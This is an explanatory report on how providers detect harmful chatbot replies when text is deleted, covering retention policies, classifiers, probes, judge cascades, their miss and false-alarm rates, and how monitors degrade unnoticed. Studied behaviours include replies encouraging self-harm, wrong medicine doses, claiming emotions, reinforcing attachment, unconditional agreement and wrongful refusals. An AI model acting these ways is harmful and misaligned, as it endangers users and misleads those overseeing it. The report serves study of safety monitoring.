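# Safety monitoring of AI chatbot replies that are generated for one user and not retained

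## What remains when a chatbot reply is not stored

An AI chatbot answers messages with text generated by a language model, a system trained on very large amounts of writing. The company that runs the model, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, is the provider. A deployer is a company that builds its own product on a provider's model, such as a bank's help desk or a companion app. A reply is the text the chatbot generates for one user in one turn. It can do harm, for example by encouraging a suicidal person or giving the wrong dose of a medicine. Safety monitoring means finding harmful replies and learning how common they are, and most of it relies on someone being able to look at the text afterwards. Some services delete the text as soon as they have delivered it, so monitoring has to rely on whatever other information remains.

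### A public post and a private reply

Social media companies developed the familiar moderation methods for public posts. A post stays at one address, many people see it, and any of them can report it. The moderator then reads the same words as the person who reported it. If the post contains a picture that investigators already know, software can recognise it by comparing the file's digital fingerprint, called a hash, with a list of hashes of banned material. Taking the post down protects everyone who has not yet seen it. Outsiders can also collect public posts in bulk and do their own counts.

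One person sees a chatbot's reply once, and they may not report a problem because they wanted the harmful content or don't realise that a confident answer is wrong. The wording is usually new, so there is no earlier copy to match it against. An investigator also can't reliably recover the reply by asking the same question again. Chatbots generally pick each next word partly at random, and the answer also depends on the earlier conversation, anything the product remembers about the user, the deployer's hidden instructions and the version of the model, which the provider may since have replaced. Asking the question fifty times gives a fair idea of how the model tends to answer, but does not establish what it told a particular user.

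### How long the text survives

"Not stored" is a loose description, because providers keep the text for a time under many of the arrangements that sound like it.

Ordinary consumer chats are kept the longest. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a ChatGPT conversation stays in the user's account until the user deletes it, even if it is archived. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat for security or legal reasons, or because it had already removed the identifying details and unlinked it from the account. An exception in Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* matters more for monitoring. Once a human reviewer has read a chat with Gemini, Google's chatbot, Google keeps that chat for up to three years, even if the user deletes their activity.

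Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a separate retention rule for chats flagged by a classifier, an automated system that scores text for a defined kind of harm. A flag may be wrong. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the text of a flagged chat to be kept for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven, so a score can be kept for five years after the text is deleted.

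Temporary chats, called incognito chats in some products, stay out of the user's history, and providers do not train models on them. The provider still keeps a copy for a while, and other people may be able to read it. Google reserves the right to have human reviewers read temporary chats to protect its users and the public. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says that eligible enterprise customers can retrieve temporary chats for 30 days, so some employers have access too.

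Deployers' software sends prompts to a model and receives replies through an API (application programming interface). By default, OpenAI copies API traffic into abuse-monitoring logs, which can hold prompts, replies and classifier outputs. It deletes these logs within 30 days unless the law or the need to protect someone requires keeping them longer. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* sets the same 30-day limit. But Anthropic's *API and data retention*, written for developers, describes a stricter default, under which the company retains no conversation content except for its newest models or where a feature needs storage. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, so a deployer would have to go by its contract.

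Google Cloud, which sells computing and AI models to businesses, logs a prompt only after a classifier has detected suspicious activity. Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring* allows the company to store such prompts for up to 90 days. An earlier version, from August 2025, set the limit at 30 days and exempted customers who paid by invoice. Google Cloud describes these as logs of prompts, and a prompt alone doesn't show what the model answered. For the models and features it designates "Advanced AI", Google Cloud also logs responses, and it warns that customers may be unable to opt out with some of them.

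Under zero data retention (ZDR), the provider does not keep prompts or replies once it has processed a request. OpenAI promises this to eligible API customers in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) and adds that its staff cannot review the content. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under its own ZDR agreements.

Two other arrangements rely more on technology than on a promise. Confidential computing processes data inside hardware that keeps it unreadable to the machine's operator and can prove which software is running. The model can also run on the user's own phone or computer, so the text need never reach a provider.

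| Grade of retention | Text | Classifier results | Account data and token counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary consumer chat | OpenAI and Anthropic: until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days. Google: 18 months by default | Anthropic: up to 7 years for flagged chats | Account data. Google keeps a record of how often someone uses Gemini until they delete the account |
| Temporary chat | OpenAI: up to 30 days. Google: 72 hours | Anthropic: up to 7 years for flagged chats in business accounts | Account data |
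| Usual abuse-monitoring window for API traffic | OpenAI and Anthropic: up to 30 days | OpenAI: in the same logs. Anthropic: up to 7 years if flagged | Account, usage and billing records |
| Logging of flagged prompts only | Google Cloud: suspicious prompts, up to 90 days | No published period | Account and billing records |
| ZDR | None by default. Anthropic: flagged text, up to 2 years | OpenAI: category and severity of an alert. Anthropic: classifier results | Account, usage and billing records |
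| Confidential computing | Unreadable to the operator; storage depends on the service | Only what the approved software releases | Depends on the service |
| Model on the user's device | None at the provider; the device may keep a history | None at the provider, unless the app sends them | At most a record of the download or the app account |

The last column changes little from one business arrangement to the next. OpenAI treats account details, usage statistics and billing information as "system data", separate from customer content. A provider that charges by the token, a fragment of a word, has to count tokens to bill its customers. It can use these counts to see that an account suddenly generated ten times its normal volume of text, but not to tell whether any of that text was dangerous.

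### What zero data retention removes, and for whom

Under ZDR, OpenAI and Anthropic differ in what they can keep from a flagged conversation. When an OpenAI system detects a risk, the company receives a limited record, called a safety signal, instead of the text. In describing a newer system that looks for patterns across interactions, OpenAI says the signal contains a category and a severity, and that its existing systems send something similar. Its staff do not see the conversation even when the system has flagged it. Anthropic may keep the prompts and replies of a flagged session for up to two years despite a ZDR agreement. An Anthropic reviewer can therefore check whether a flag was right, while an OpenAI reviewer normally depends on the customer to share the material. After giving written notice, however, OpenAI can withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models to investigate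 severe risks, and then keep and read flagged content. Under their terms, neither company keeps a harmful reply that no classifier flagged.

Neither company applies ZDR to every feature. An OpenAI customer with ZDR who uses stored conversations, uploaded files or batch jobs may leave text on OpenAI's servers, in some cases until the customer deletes it. Some eligible features also leave short-lived traces. OpenAI may hold encrypted intermediate calculations from a prompt for up to 24 hours so that the model does not have to repeat them, and one Anthropic feature briefly keeps hashes and estimated token counts to compare one request with the next. These traces help the service run but are of little use for monitoring. Software can use a hash to check whether two texts are identical, but nobody can recover a reply from it. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*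 requires customers to take specific actions in several areas, including abuse logging.

OpenAI also offers an intermediate setting, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customer content out of the abuse logs but still lets a deployer have OpenAI store conversations for the product's own use. Microsoft, which offers OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, warns customers who modify abuse monitoring that detection may be less accurate without human review, but it doesn't say how much less.

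Zero data retention (ZDR) mostly does not cover consumer chatbots. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reported in August 2026 that ZDR never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. Anthropic also excludes its Free, Pro, Max and Ultra plans. When a court ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, the order covered those ChatGPT plans that existed at the time. It did not affect ZDR traffic because none was stored, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). For the newest models, the difference between consumer and ZDR services is smaller, since Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a default minimum retention period of 30 days for them.

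The gap lies mainly in business products and in private or local services designed so that the operator cannot read the text. But ordinary people use business products too. A teenager talking to a companion app, or a patient asking a clinic's assistant a question, may be using a model under zero data retention (ZDR) without having heard the term.

### Who else holds a copy

A provider can delete only its own copy, not the deployer's records. In the basic form of these APIs, the model has no memory between requests, so the deployer's software resends the whole conversation at every turn. Anthropic tells ZDR customers to do this instead of using its server-side threads. The deployer's server or the user's device must therefore store the text for at least as long as the conversation lasts. Many deployers will want to keep it longer so that users can return to old chats.

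OpenAI makes customers who turn on ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring responsible for their users' compliance with its policies and for any moderation and reporting the law requires. A large deployer with its own safety staff may be better placed than OpenAI to do this work, since it knows what the product is for and who uses it. A two-person start-up has the same duties but may have nobody to carry them out.

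Cloud companies may also keep replies. Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs other firms' models through its Bedrock service, which makes AWS the provider there. For most OpenAI models on Bedrock, AWS keeps classifier-flagged traffic for up to 30 days and does not share it with OpenAI, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. OpenAI's safety team could therefore be unaware of a harmful reply from an OpenAI model while AWS still has the text. Eligible customers can ask AWS to keep nothing.

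A customised version of ChatGPT can send data to another company's service during a conversation. OpenAI warns that the other company may keep the data for longer than 30 days, even if the chat was temporary.

Some chatbot web pages send text from the conversation to outside companies. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 popular chatbots in the Chrome browser and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen of the sites shared some information with at least one outside company, and fifteen passed on the address or identifier of the conversation. Three sites, Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, sent readable pieces of both prompt and reply to Microsoft Clarity, a session-replay service that reconstructs what a visitor saw on the screen. In principle, the owner of such a site could replay a reply after the model's provider had deleted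 it. Seven of the chatbots had a private mode, in which the researchers saw no conversation content or identity reach a third party. They ran one short exchange in each mode and captured only what left the browser, so they could not detect anything that companies pass on from their own servers.

### Requests, replies and injuries

A harmful request, a harmful reply and an injury are separate events, though discussions of chatbot harm easily confuse them. Each can happen without the others. If a user asks how to poison a relative and the chatbot refuses to answer, there is a harmful request but no harmful reply. A parent might reasonably ask how much fever medicine to give a small child and get a reply that is dangerous because the dose is wrong by a factor of ten. Whether the child is harmed then depends on whether the parent notices the error. An injury can also follow a long series of replies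 that each look harmless, or happen to someone who would have been hurt without any chatbot.

Google Cloud's log of suspicious prompts is evidence about users' requests. Anthropic's retention rule depends on whether a chat or session violated its usage policy, so a count of flagged chats and sessions may mix what users asked for with what Claude wrote. Injuries are recorded in hospital notes, police files and coroners' findings, but the people who wrote those records may not have asked about a chatbot. Injuries can also come to light months later, after a 30-day log has been deleted. A reported fall in flagged prompts is therefore evidence about users' behaviour, but may not be evidence about injuries.

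### Measuring harm in 10,000 conversations

Suppose a chatbot holds 10,000 conversations in a week (an invented figure), and someone with perfect knowledge could sort them by whether any reply encourages self-harm.

| | Classifier flags it | Classifier does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| No harmful reply | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| Total | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

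Sensitivity is the share of truly harmful items that the classifier flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it correctly leaves alone, 9,751 of 9,950, or 98%. The harm rate is the number of harmful events divided by a stated denominator, and here it is 50 in 10,000 conversations, or 0.5%. The classifier flags 2.39% of conversations, almost five times as many, because even a small error rate produces many false alarms when nearly everything is harmless:

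flag rate = sensitivity × harm rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − harm rate)

With these numbers, 0.80 × 0.005 + 0.02 × 0.995 = 0.0239.

The choice of denominator can change the reported rate of harm. Suppose 2,000 people held the 10,000 conversations. If ten of them had all 50 bad conversations, 0.5% of users received a harmful reply, but if 50 different people had one each, 2.5% did. A provider might instead count replies, or user-weeks (one user active for one week).

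Exposure is the number of occasions when a given harm could have occurred. Suppose users brought up self-harm in 400 of 10,000 conversations, and the chatbot gave a harmful reply in 50 of those and in no others. It failed in 12.5% of the conversations where failure was possible. If the number of such conversations doubles the following week, while the total and the model's behavior stay the same, the harm rate across all conversations rises from 0.5% to 1%. Without a figure for exposure, the model would seem to have gotten worse.

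How much of the table a provider can fill in depends on what it has kept. With a 30-day log of all text, reviewers can read conversations from every cell. If the provider keeps only flagged conversations, reviewers can separate the 40 real cases from the 199 false alarms, but they cannot find the 10 that the classifier missed. A provider that keeps only safety signals and usage counts knows that 239 of 10,000 conversations were flagged, but cannot break down those numbers further on its own. If the model runs on the user's device, the provider may not even know the total number of conversations.

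## Classifiers that check a reply before it is deleted

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a provider has the full text of a reply only while it processes the request. Software has to check the text in that time, since no staff could read every reply as it appears. The check can block a dangerous reply, and it can save a short record. If nobody reports the reply, that record may be the provider's only evidence for estimating how often its model gives harmful answers.

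### One request from start to finish

Suppose a father asks a clinic's chat assistant how much fever medicine to give a child who weighs 15 kilograms. The clinic's software adds its hidden instructions and the earlier messages to his question and sends everything to the AI provider.

A classifier scores this prompt before the model generates anything. The score is typically between 0 and 1, and the provider flags prompts that score above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more harmful text but causes more false alarms. The father's question passes, but the system could have refused at this point if he had asked how to make a nerve agent.

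The model then generates the reply one token at a time, and the words usually appear on the screen as it goes. Every few tokens, a classifier scores the text so far. It works better if it also has the prompt, because a reply such as "twice that amount is fine" is harmless if the question was about raisins in a cake but dangerous if it was about paracetamol. When a score crosses the threshold, the system cuts the reply off, though the user can still read the part already on the screen. Holding back the whole reply until the check is finished would avoid this but make everyone wait. A system can also redirect a conversation rather than block the reply or let it pass, as OpenAI does with a real-time router for sensitive conversations.

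A reply that tells the father to give ten times the right dose may well pass the classifier. The main text filters in Microsoft's Azure service cover hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and a wrong dose in a polite medical answer fits none of these categories.

After delivery, the provider discards the prompt and the reply, usually keeping only a safety signal or the classifier's results. Filtering itself does not require storage. Microsoft says its Azure filters analyse text without keeping it, and OpenAI retains nothing that deployers send to its separate moderation service. Even under zero data retention (ZDR), OpenAI keeps an uploaded image for human review if a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires the company to report such material.

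A check that only counts harmful replies can be slower than one that blocks them, because it could run after the user has read the reply, provided it finishes before the provider deletes the text. It would be too late to protect that user, but the provider could still learn that its model had given a harmful reply, such as a wrong dose. OpenAI's existing checks under zero data retention (ZDR) evaluate each interaction separately, so they cannot find misuse that becomes visible only over several conversations.

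### Text classifiers, probes, judges and cascades

A text classifier is a separate model, usually much smaller than the chatbot, trained on labelled examples. It uses only the text, so a deployer can run one on replies from any company's model. Its accuracy is limited by the examples it was trained on. Microsoft trained and tested its four filters in eight languages and warns that quality may vary in others. A low flag rate among Polish or Tamil speakers could therefore mean that the replies are safer or that the filter misses more harmful ones.

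A probe reads the chatbot's activations, the numbers the model computes on its way to each token. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w the list of weights, b a constant, and σ a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe adds very little computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion. But a probe requires access to the model's internals, which a deployer renting the model through an API doesn't have. A provider also has to train a new probe when it changes the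 model.

Training a probe to work during streaming is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. Two replies may open with the same harmless sentences before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of one half throughout the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic avoided this by giving most weight in training to the places where the probe's score was highest. They also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger a flag.

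A judge is a general-purpose language model that is given a written definition of a harm and checks whether a reply fits it. To look for a new harm, the provider rewrites the definition instead of collecting thousands of labeled examples. OpenAI has released one such model, gpt-oss-safeguard, with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. OpenAI recommends it where getting an explanation with each label matters more than speed.

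Judges are not always more accurate than trained classifiers. OpenAI observed that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can outperform its judge, gpt-oss-safeguard. Using a larger judge may not improve accuracy much. On ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with an open-source chatbot, the 20-billion-parameter version of gpt-oss-safeguard had an F1 score of 79.9% and the 120-billion-parameter version had 79.3%. F1 combines sensitivity with precision, the share of flags that are correct, and is high only if both are high.

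Running a judge on every reply is expensive, and nearly all replies are harmless. In a cascade, a cheaper screen scores every reply and passes a small share to the judge. The screen can produce many false alarms because the judge will clear most of them, but harmful replies that the screen misses never reach the judge and can't be caught later. If the screen catches 90 of 100 harmful replies and the judge confirms 85% of those, the cascade catches about 76.

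### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic's production design is a cascade that uses a probe as its screen and covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developers wrote a "constitution", a set of plain-language rules, and generated synthetic training conversations from it. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but prohibit help with making banned chemical weapons.

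The probe scores every exchange while Claude generates its reply. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, adapted from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads both the prompt and the reply. The final score is a weighted sum, 55% from the probe and 45% from the second classifier. Combining them helps because their errors overlap less than those of two text classifiers.

Anthropic ran this system in the background on live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal.

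Cunningham and colleagues compared the computation used by four designs, on a scale where the older system, with its separate classifiers for prompts and replies, is 100. A single classifier that read both used 150, a cascade of two text classifiers used 27.8, and the cascade with the probe used 3.5. The "40x" saving in the paper's abstract is relative to the single classifier. Relative to the older system, the saving is closer to 29 times. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the added computation at about 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the first generation. At 1%, the added computation is no longer much of a reason to leave replies unchecked, at least for a provider that can read its own model's activations.

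The paper defines the system's 0.05% refusal rate as the share of all queries refused, although Anthropic describes it as the rate on harmless queries. The paper reports no check of which refusals were mistakes. Some of the 500 refusals per million queries may have been correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the share of traffic that the system wrongly refused. Anthropic reports an 87% fall from the original 0.38%, but the fall is smaller against the paper's baseline, an older design that refused 0.073% of production queries. The two intermediate designs refused slightly fewer queries than the final one, 0.038% and 0.036%.

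The live trial doesn't show how many dangerous replies went unflagged, because counting them would require finding them in the other 99.95% of traffic. A low refusal rate also doesn't mean that most flags are right. Suppose, for illustration, that two queries in a million really sought help with a weapon. At least 498 of the 500 refusals per million would then be false alarms, and a provider that had kept only a category and a severity for each could not tell which refusals were correct.

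### How many documented failures the filters catch

Anthropic's classifier looks for a narrow kind of content that its developers could define in advance, but the failures that have embarrassed companies in public are much more varied. In *RealHarm*, Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues (2025) reviewed more than 700 reported incidents, mostly from the AI Incident Database, and kept those where all or a large part of the exact conversation was public, which gave them 68 unsafe conversations. In one, Meta's BlenderBot wrongly called a Dutch politician a terrorist. They also made a safe version of each conversation by having GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's side and then correcting the draft by hand.

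The researchers, from the testing company Giskard, ran ten moderation systems on both sets. They also tried three general-purpose language models as judges.

| System | Unsafe conversations flagged, of 68 | Safe conversations flagged, of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard | 52 (76%) | 35 (51%) |
| LangChain evaluator | 47 (69%) | 8 (12%) |
| Lakera | 38 (56%) | 33 (49%) |
| Granite Guardian | 34 (50%) | 17 (25%) |
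| Azure AI Content Safety | 33 (49%) | 1 (1%) |
| Llama Guard with Prompt Guard | 29 (43%) | 12 (18%) |
| Mistral Moderation | 29 (43%) | 19 (28%) |
| ShieldGemma | 24 (35%) | 12 (18%) |
| OpenAI Moderation | 8 (12%) | 0 |
| Perspective | 7 (10%) | 0 |
| *Judge:* GPT-4o | 61 (90%) | 5 (7%) |
| *Judge:* Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 (88%) | 3 (4%) |
| *Judge:* Gemini 1.5 Pro | 51 (75%) | 2 (3%) |

The table above gives false alarms as a percentage of the 68 safe conversations. These percentages differ from the paper's "FPR" (false positive rate) column, which actually gives the share of each system's flags that were wrong.

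Six of the ten moderation systems missed more than half of the unsafe conversations, and a seventh, Granite Guardian, missed exactly half. Le Jeune and colleagues give several reasons for the misses. About a third of the incidents involved misinformation, which a filter can't detect without a reliable source to compare it with. Some replies were harmful only in the context of earlier messages, and many of the systems could not process a whole conversation. Others broke rules specific to one business, which a general filter does not have access to, as when a chatbot promised a discount that the company did not offer.

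The judges did better partly because they received the whole conversation and a description of the ten hazard categories, which the researchers had drawn from these same incidents. The moderation systems used the categories their makers had built in. For systems that handled only single messages, the researchers counted an unsafe conversation as caught if any message triggered a flag, including one from the user. In the safe set, they checked only the chatbot's messages. In some of the catches, the system may therefore have flagged only the user's alarming question and missed the harmful reply.

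Le Jeune and colleagues warn against treating such a small set as a quantitative benchmark. It includes only incidents that were publicly reported and damaged the company that ran the chatbot, so it leaves out errors such as a wrong medicine dose that a parent never mentioned to anyone. The even split between safe and unsafe conversations also makes it harder to see how many false alarms ordinary traffic would produce. If 50 of 10,000 conversations were harmful, GPT-4o's rates would give about 45 correct flags and 730 false ones. In practice there might be fewer false alarms, because the safe conversations in the set are repaired versions of ones that had gone wrong, and most real chats are less extreme.

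### Harm without alarming words

A reply can encourage suicide in affectionate language that a filter for violent or abusive text would miss. *Do You Feel Comfortable?* (Park, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025) proposes GAUGE, a detector for this kind of emotional steering. Before producing each token, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. GAUGE takes the probabilities of words in a fixed emotion lexicon, including words that never appear in the reply. It averages these probabilities over the reply and compares the result with a profile learned from dialogues labelled as harmful or safe.

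On a public set of dialogues where the danger depends on context, GAUGE reached an AUROC of 0.67, against 0.59 for Llama Guard 3, Meta's text classifier. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful dialogue gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one, so guessing would give 0.5. GAUGE adds only 2 to 3% to the running time, but its accuracy is still weak. It may flag empathetic replies as harmful, because sentences like "I understand why you feel hopeless" express negative emotion, and it may miss slang and emojis. Park and colleagues gave each dialogue a single score, so their test does not show that GAUGE can track a user's decline over weeks.

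Researchers at Microsoft start from the view that the harm itself is out of a classifier's reach. The same affectionate message may be pleasant for one person and feed another's dependence, and the difference lies in the user's life. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, therefore count specific behaviours in the chatbot's replies that could plausibly lead to psychological harm. They chose eight. Four concern how the chatbot presents itself:

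- claiming to be conscious
- claiming human experience, such as a childhood or a career
- claiming a physical body
- claiming real emotions

The remaining behaviours concern the relationship with the user:

- reinforcing attachment, for instance by asking the user to stay because the chatbot would be lonely
- presenting itself as a replacement for other people
- promising to agree with the user whatever the evidence
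- helping the user invade someone else's privacy

The definitions include exceptions. "I'm happy to help" does not count as a claim to have emotions, for example.

Too few labelled examples existed, so the researchers made their own. For each behaviour, software wrote 700 single messages and 300 longer scenarios intended to provoke it, excluding requests for fiction or role-play. The researchers sent these mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and collected 47,062 usable replies. A GPT-5.4 model then judged nearly every reply three times for each behaviour, and the majority verdict became the label. DeepSeek's model judged privacy violations instead, because the GPT-5.4 model did not reliably return a verdict on them. This produced 373,873 labels, 2.7% of them positive.

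One human annotator checked 2,959 of the labels, chosen to include enough of the rare positives, and agreed with the judge on 92.4%. Agreement ranged from 83.1% to 98.9% across behaviours. The final test used some of these human labels, so each detector's precision and sensitivity measure how well it matched one person's reading of the definitions.

Akpinar and colleagues compared four detectors: a linear model, a neural network, the judge and a cascade. The linear model and the neural network work from an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers that represents the content of a reply. The cascade screens replies with the linear model, using a threshold set to let through at least 90% of true cases, and flags a behaviour only if the judge agrees. All four work on replies from any company's chatbot, without access to its activations.

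| Detector | Precision | Sensitivity | WildChat replies flagged | DelusionEval replies flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.76 | 0.74 | 3.2% | 37.8% |
| Neural network | 0.80 | 0.71 | 3.8% | 32.7% |
| Judge | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.4% | 21.5% |
| Cascade | 0.86 | 0.76 | 1.5% | 14.9% |

Precision and sensitivity are averages over the eight behaviours, measured on the human-labelled test set. The cascade had the highest precision and was only slightly less sensitive than the judge alone. All four detectors did worst on claims of emotion, with F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.58, probably because politeness and feeling are hard to tell apart in writing.

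The cascade avoids a larger share of judge calls when the behaviour is rarer. On the test set, it needed 73% fewer calls than a judge that checked everything, and on WildChat, a public collection of conversations with the older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, it needed 97.1% fewer. The WildChat sample had 10,066 replies, which gave about 80,500 combinations of reply and behaviour, and the judge had to examine only about 2,300 of those combinations.

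### Four rates from the same replies

All four detectors scored the same WildChat replies, and their flag rates ranged from 0.4% for the judge (about 40 replies) to 3.8% for the neural network (about 380). Readers could draw opposite conclusions about the same chatbot depending on which figure a company published as the rate of risky behaviour. The true rate is unknown because nobody had labelled these replies for the eight behaviours, and without such labels the flag rates can't be corrected for classifier error.

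The cascade flags a behaviour only when both the linear model and the judge do, so it should flag no more replies than the judge alone. This holds on DelusionEval, which draws on chat logs donated by people whose conversations showed signs of delusion. There the cascade flagged 14.9% of replies and the judge 21.5%. On WildChat, strangely, the cascade flagged more than the judge, 1.5% compared with 0.4%.

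Akpinar and colleagues do not explain this. The judge's answers vary somewhat from run to run, so a few replies could have been judged differently if the cascade used fresh calls, but that is unlikely to produce nearly four times as many flags. They also report that the cascade flagged no single behaviour in more than 0.2% of WildChat replies. To reach 1.5% overall, almost all eight behaviours would have to be close to that maximum, with hardly any reply flagged for more than one. An accidental swap of the judge's and the cascade's figures would explain both oddities, but that is only a guess. Until someone resolves this, neither figure is safe to use alone. The spread between detectors would be just as wide after a swap.

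Results on DelusionEval suggest that safety flags could be useful even without the text of the replies. Across 6,237 replies in 705 conversations, flags clustered. After the cascade flagged a reply for reinforcing attachment, it was 7.3 times as likely as usual to flag the next reply for the same behaviour, and 3.6 times as likely in the case of claims of emotion. Different behaviours also tended to appear in the same reply. An ordered record of flags could therefore distinguish a single odd remark from a conversation in which the chatbot keeps telling the user that it misses them. Whether such runs of flags predict harm to the user is untested, and Akpinar and colleagues warn against using the flags to judge individual users.

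### What a provider loses with the text

A provider that still has the conversation can investigate a flag. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers read a flagged ChatGPT conversation alongside the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They decide whether to dismiss the flag, act on it or pass it on for a closer look. OpenAI says it does this because automated systems may detect a warning sign without capturing what the person meant. For example, a classifier could assign the same category and severity to a thriller writer's conversation and to one with someone planning an attack.

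Reviewers who can read the text can also correct the classifier. They label a false alarm as harmless, developers add it to the training data, and the next version is less likely to repeat the error. A provider that has only the safety signal can't relabel anything. OpenAI depends on its customers to share the text, and they have much more reason to contest a wrong flag than to send in a harmful reply that the classifier missed. The corrections that reach the provider will therefore tend to make the classifier more lenient.

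Deletion also rules out searching past traffic for a newly recognised harm, whereas a provider with a 30-day log can search the past month. If a provider that deletes replies adopts Microsoft's eight definitions today, it can start counting with the next reply, but it can't find out whether its chatbot was telling users last spring that it would be lonely without them. It therefore wouldn't know whether the behaviour was new or whether the latest model had made it worse. Old classifier scores don't help, because they cover only the harms the provider was checking for when the text existed.

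Anthropic retains data from its newest models, including Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for at least 30 days. This lets its staff test a new classifier on a month of real use, but gives customers somewhat less privacy. OpenAI wants to offer businesses its most advanced models without retaining their data, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

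A classifier can also become less accurate without anyone noticing. This can happen when users take up new slang, a deployer opens its product to teenagers, or the provider updates the model and its replies change style. Suppose again that a chatbot has 10,000 conversations a week, 50 of them harmful, and that its classifier catches 40 of those and raises 199 false alarms. If the classifier's sensitivity falls by half, it misses 30 harmful conversations instead of 10, but total weekly flags drop only from 239 to 219. Ordinary variation from one week to the next could easily produce a drop of that size.

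A large change in the flag rate is easier to see but hard to interpret. The model may have improved, users may be asking about other things, or the provider may have replaced the classifier. Storing the classifier's version with every signal would show whether it was replaced. Someone has to read some replies, including unflagged ones, to tell the other two causes apart.

### Synthetic data and shared transcripts as substitutes

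Supporters of deletion can argue that developers don't need customers' conversations to build or test a classifier. Anthropic generated training data for its weapons classifier from written rules, and Microsoft's researchers produced 47,062 replies without using any customer chats. To test their detectors on more natural language, they used existing collections of real conversations. Akpinar and colleagues recommend this approach when it would be undesirable or impossible for staff to read live conversations.

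Much of this argument is convincing. A provider that learns of a new harm can write a definition, generate examples, and run a tested detector without reading anyone's messages. It can also repeat the same test every month to check whether a classifier update has broken anything. Transcripts that users have agreed to share add the typos and abrupt changes of subject that invented conversations tend to lack. These methods improve future counts, though they cannot recover replies that have already been deleted.

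The approach is weaker when a provider wants to use the scores to estimate how often a behaviour occurs. A detector is well calibrated if its scores match real frequencies. For example, about 80% of the replies it scores 0.8 should show the behaviour. Akpinar and colleagues caution that calibration depends on the data and that providers should not assume it carries over to live traffic.

A detector's scores can become miscalibrated simply because the behaviour is rarer in live replies than in the calibration set. Suppose half the replies in the calibration set show the behaviour, and a particular score means an 80% probability, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 1% of live replies show the behaviour and nothing else differs, the odds become 4 to 99, and the same score means about 4%. A provider could correct for this if it knew the live rate, but it is using the detector to estimate that rate.

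No such formula can fix errors caused by differences in language. The Microsoft team left role-play out of its synthetic data, then tested its detectors on 7,637 replies from the companion chatbot Replika, taken from excerpts that users had posted on Reddit. The judge flagged 26.7% of the replies for claiming a physical body. More than three-quarters of the flagged replies contained actions written between asterisks, like stage directions. The judge may have wrongly flagged fiction, or correctly flagged real claims that the trained detectors missed. The researchers could not tell which without more human labels.

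The researchers also checked by hand a sample of 100 flags from the linear model and the cascade on the Replika excerpts. They estimated the linear model's precision at 38%, compared with 76% on the human-labelled test set. The cascade's precision fell less, from 86% on the test set to an estimated 76% on the excerpts. Because the sample was small, the margins of error were wide, and the Replika estimates cover only six of the eight behaviours.

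## Sampling and the estimation of a harm rate

A provider can estimate how often its chatbot gives harmful replies by having people read a sample of conversations or by counting classifier flags. Human reviewers need stored text. Classifiers can finish before the provider deletes the text, but they make mistakes. When Microsoft's researchers ran four detectors on the same WildChat replies, the share flagged ranged from 0.4% to 3.8%, depending on the detector. Statistical methods can turn either kind of evidence into a rate with a margin of error, but most need at least some text that a person has read.

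### Ways of drawing the sample

In a uniform random sample, every item has the same chance of selection, so the proportion of harmful items in the sample is a fair estimate of the proportion among all the items the provider could have drawn. The provider has to decide whether an item is a message, a conversation or a user, and this choice can change the estimate.

An estimated rate can depend on whether the sample is drawn from messages or from conversations. OpenAI Signals, a monthly data series on ChatGPT use, samples messages at random, whereas an earlier paper by OpenAI and Harvard researchers sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Data* (2026) compared the two. Requests for information made up 24% of use by mid-2025 in the paper but 18.3% of messages in June 2025 in Signals, although both used the same classifier prompts. OpenAI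 acknowledges that the sampling method causes some of the variation. A conversation with 500 messages is 500 times as likely to enter a sample of messages as a conversation with one message. If harm builds up in long conversations, a sample of messages will therefore show more of it than a sample of conversations.

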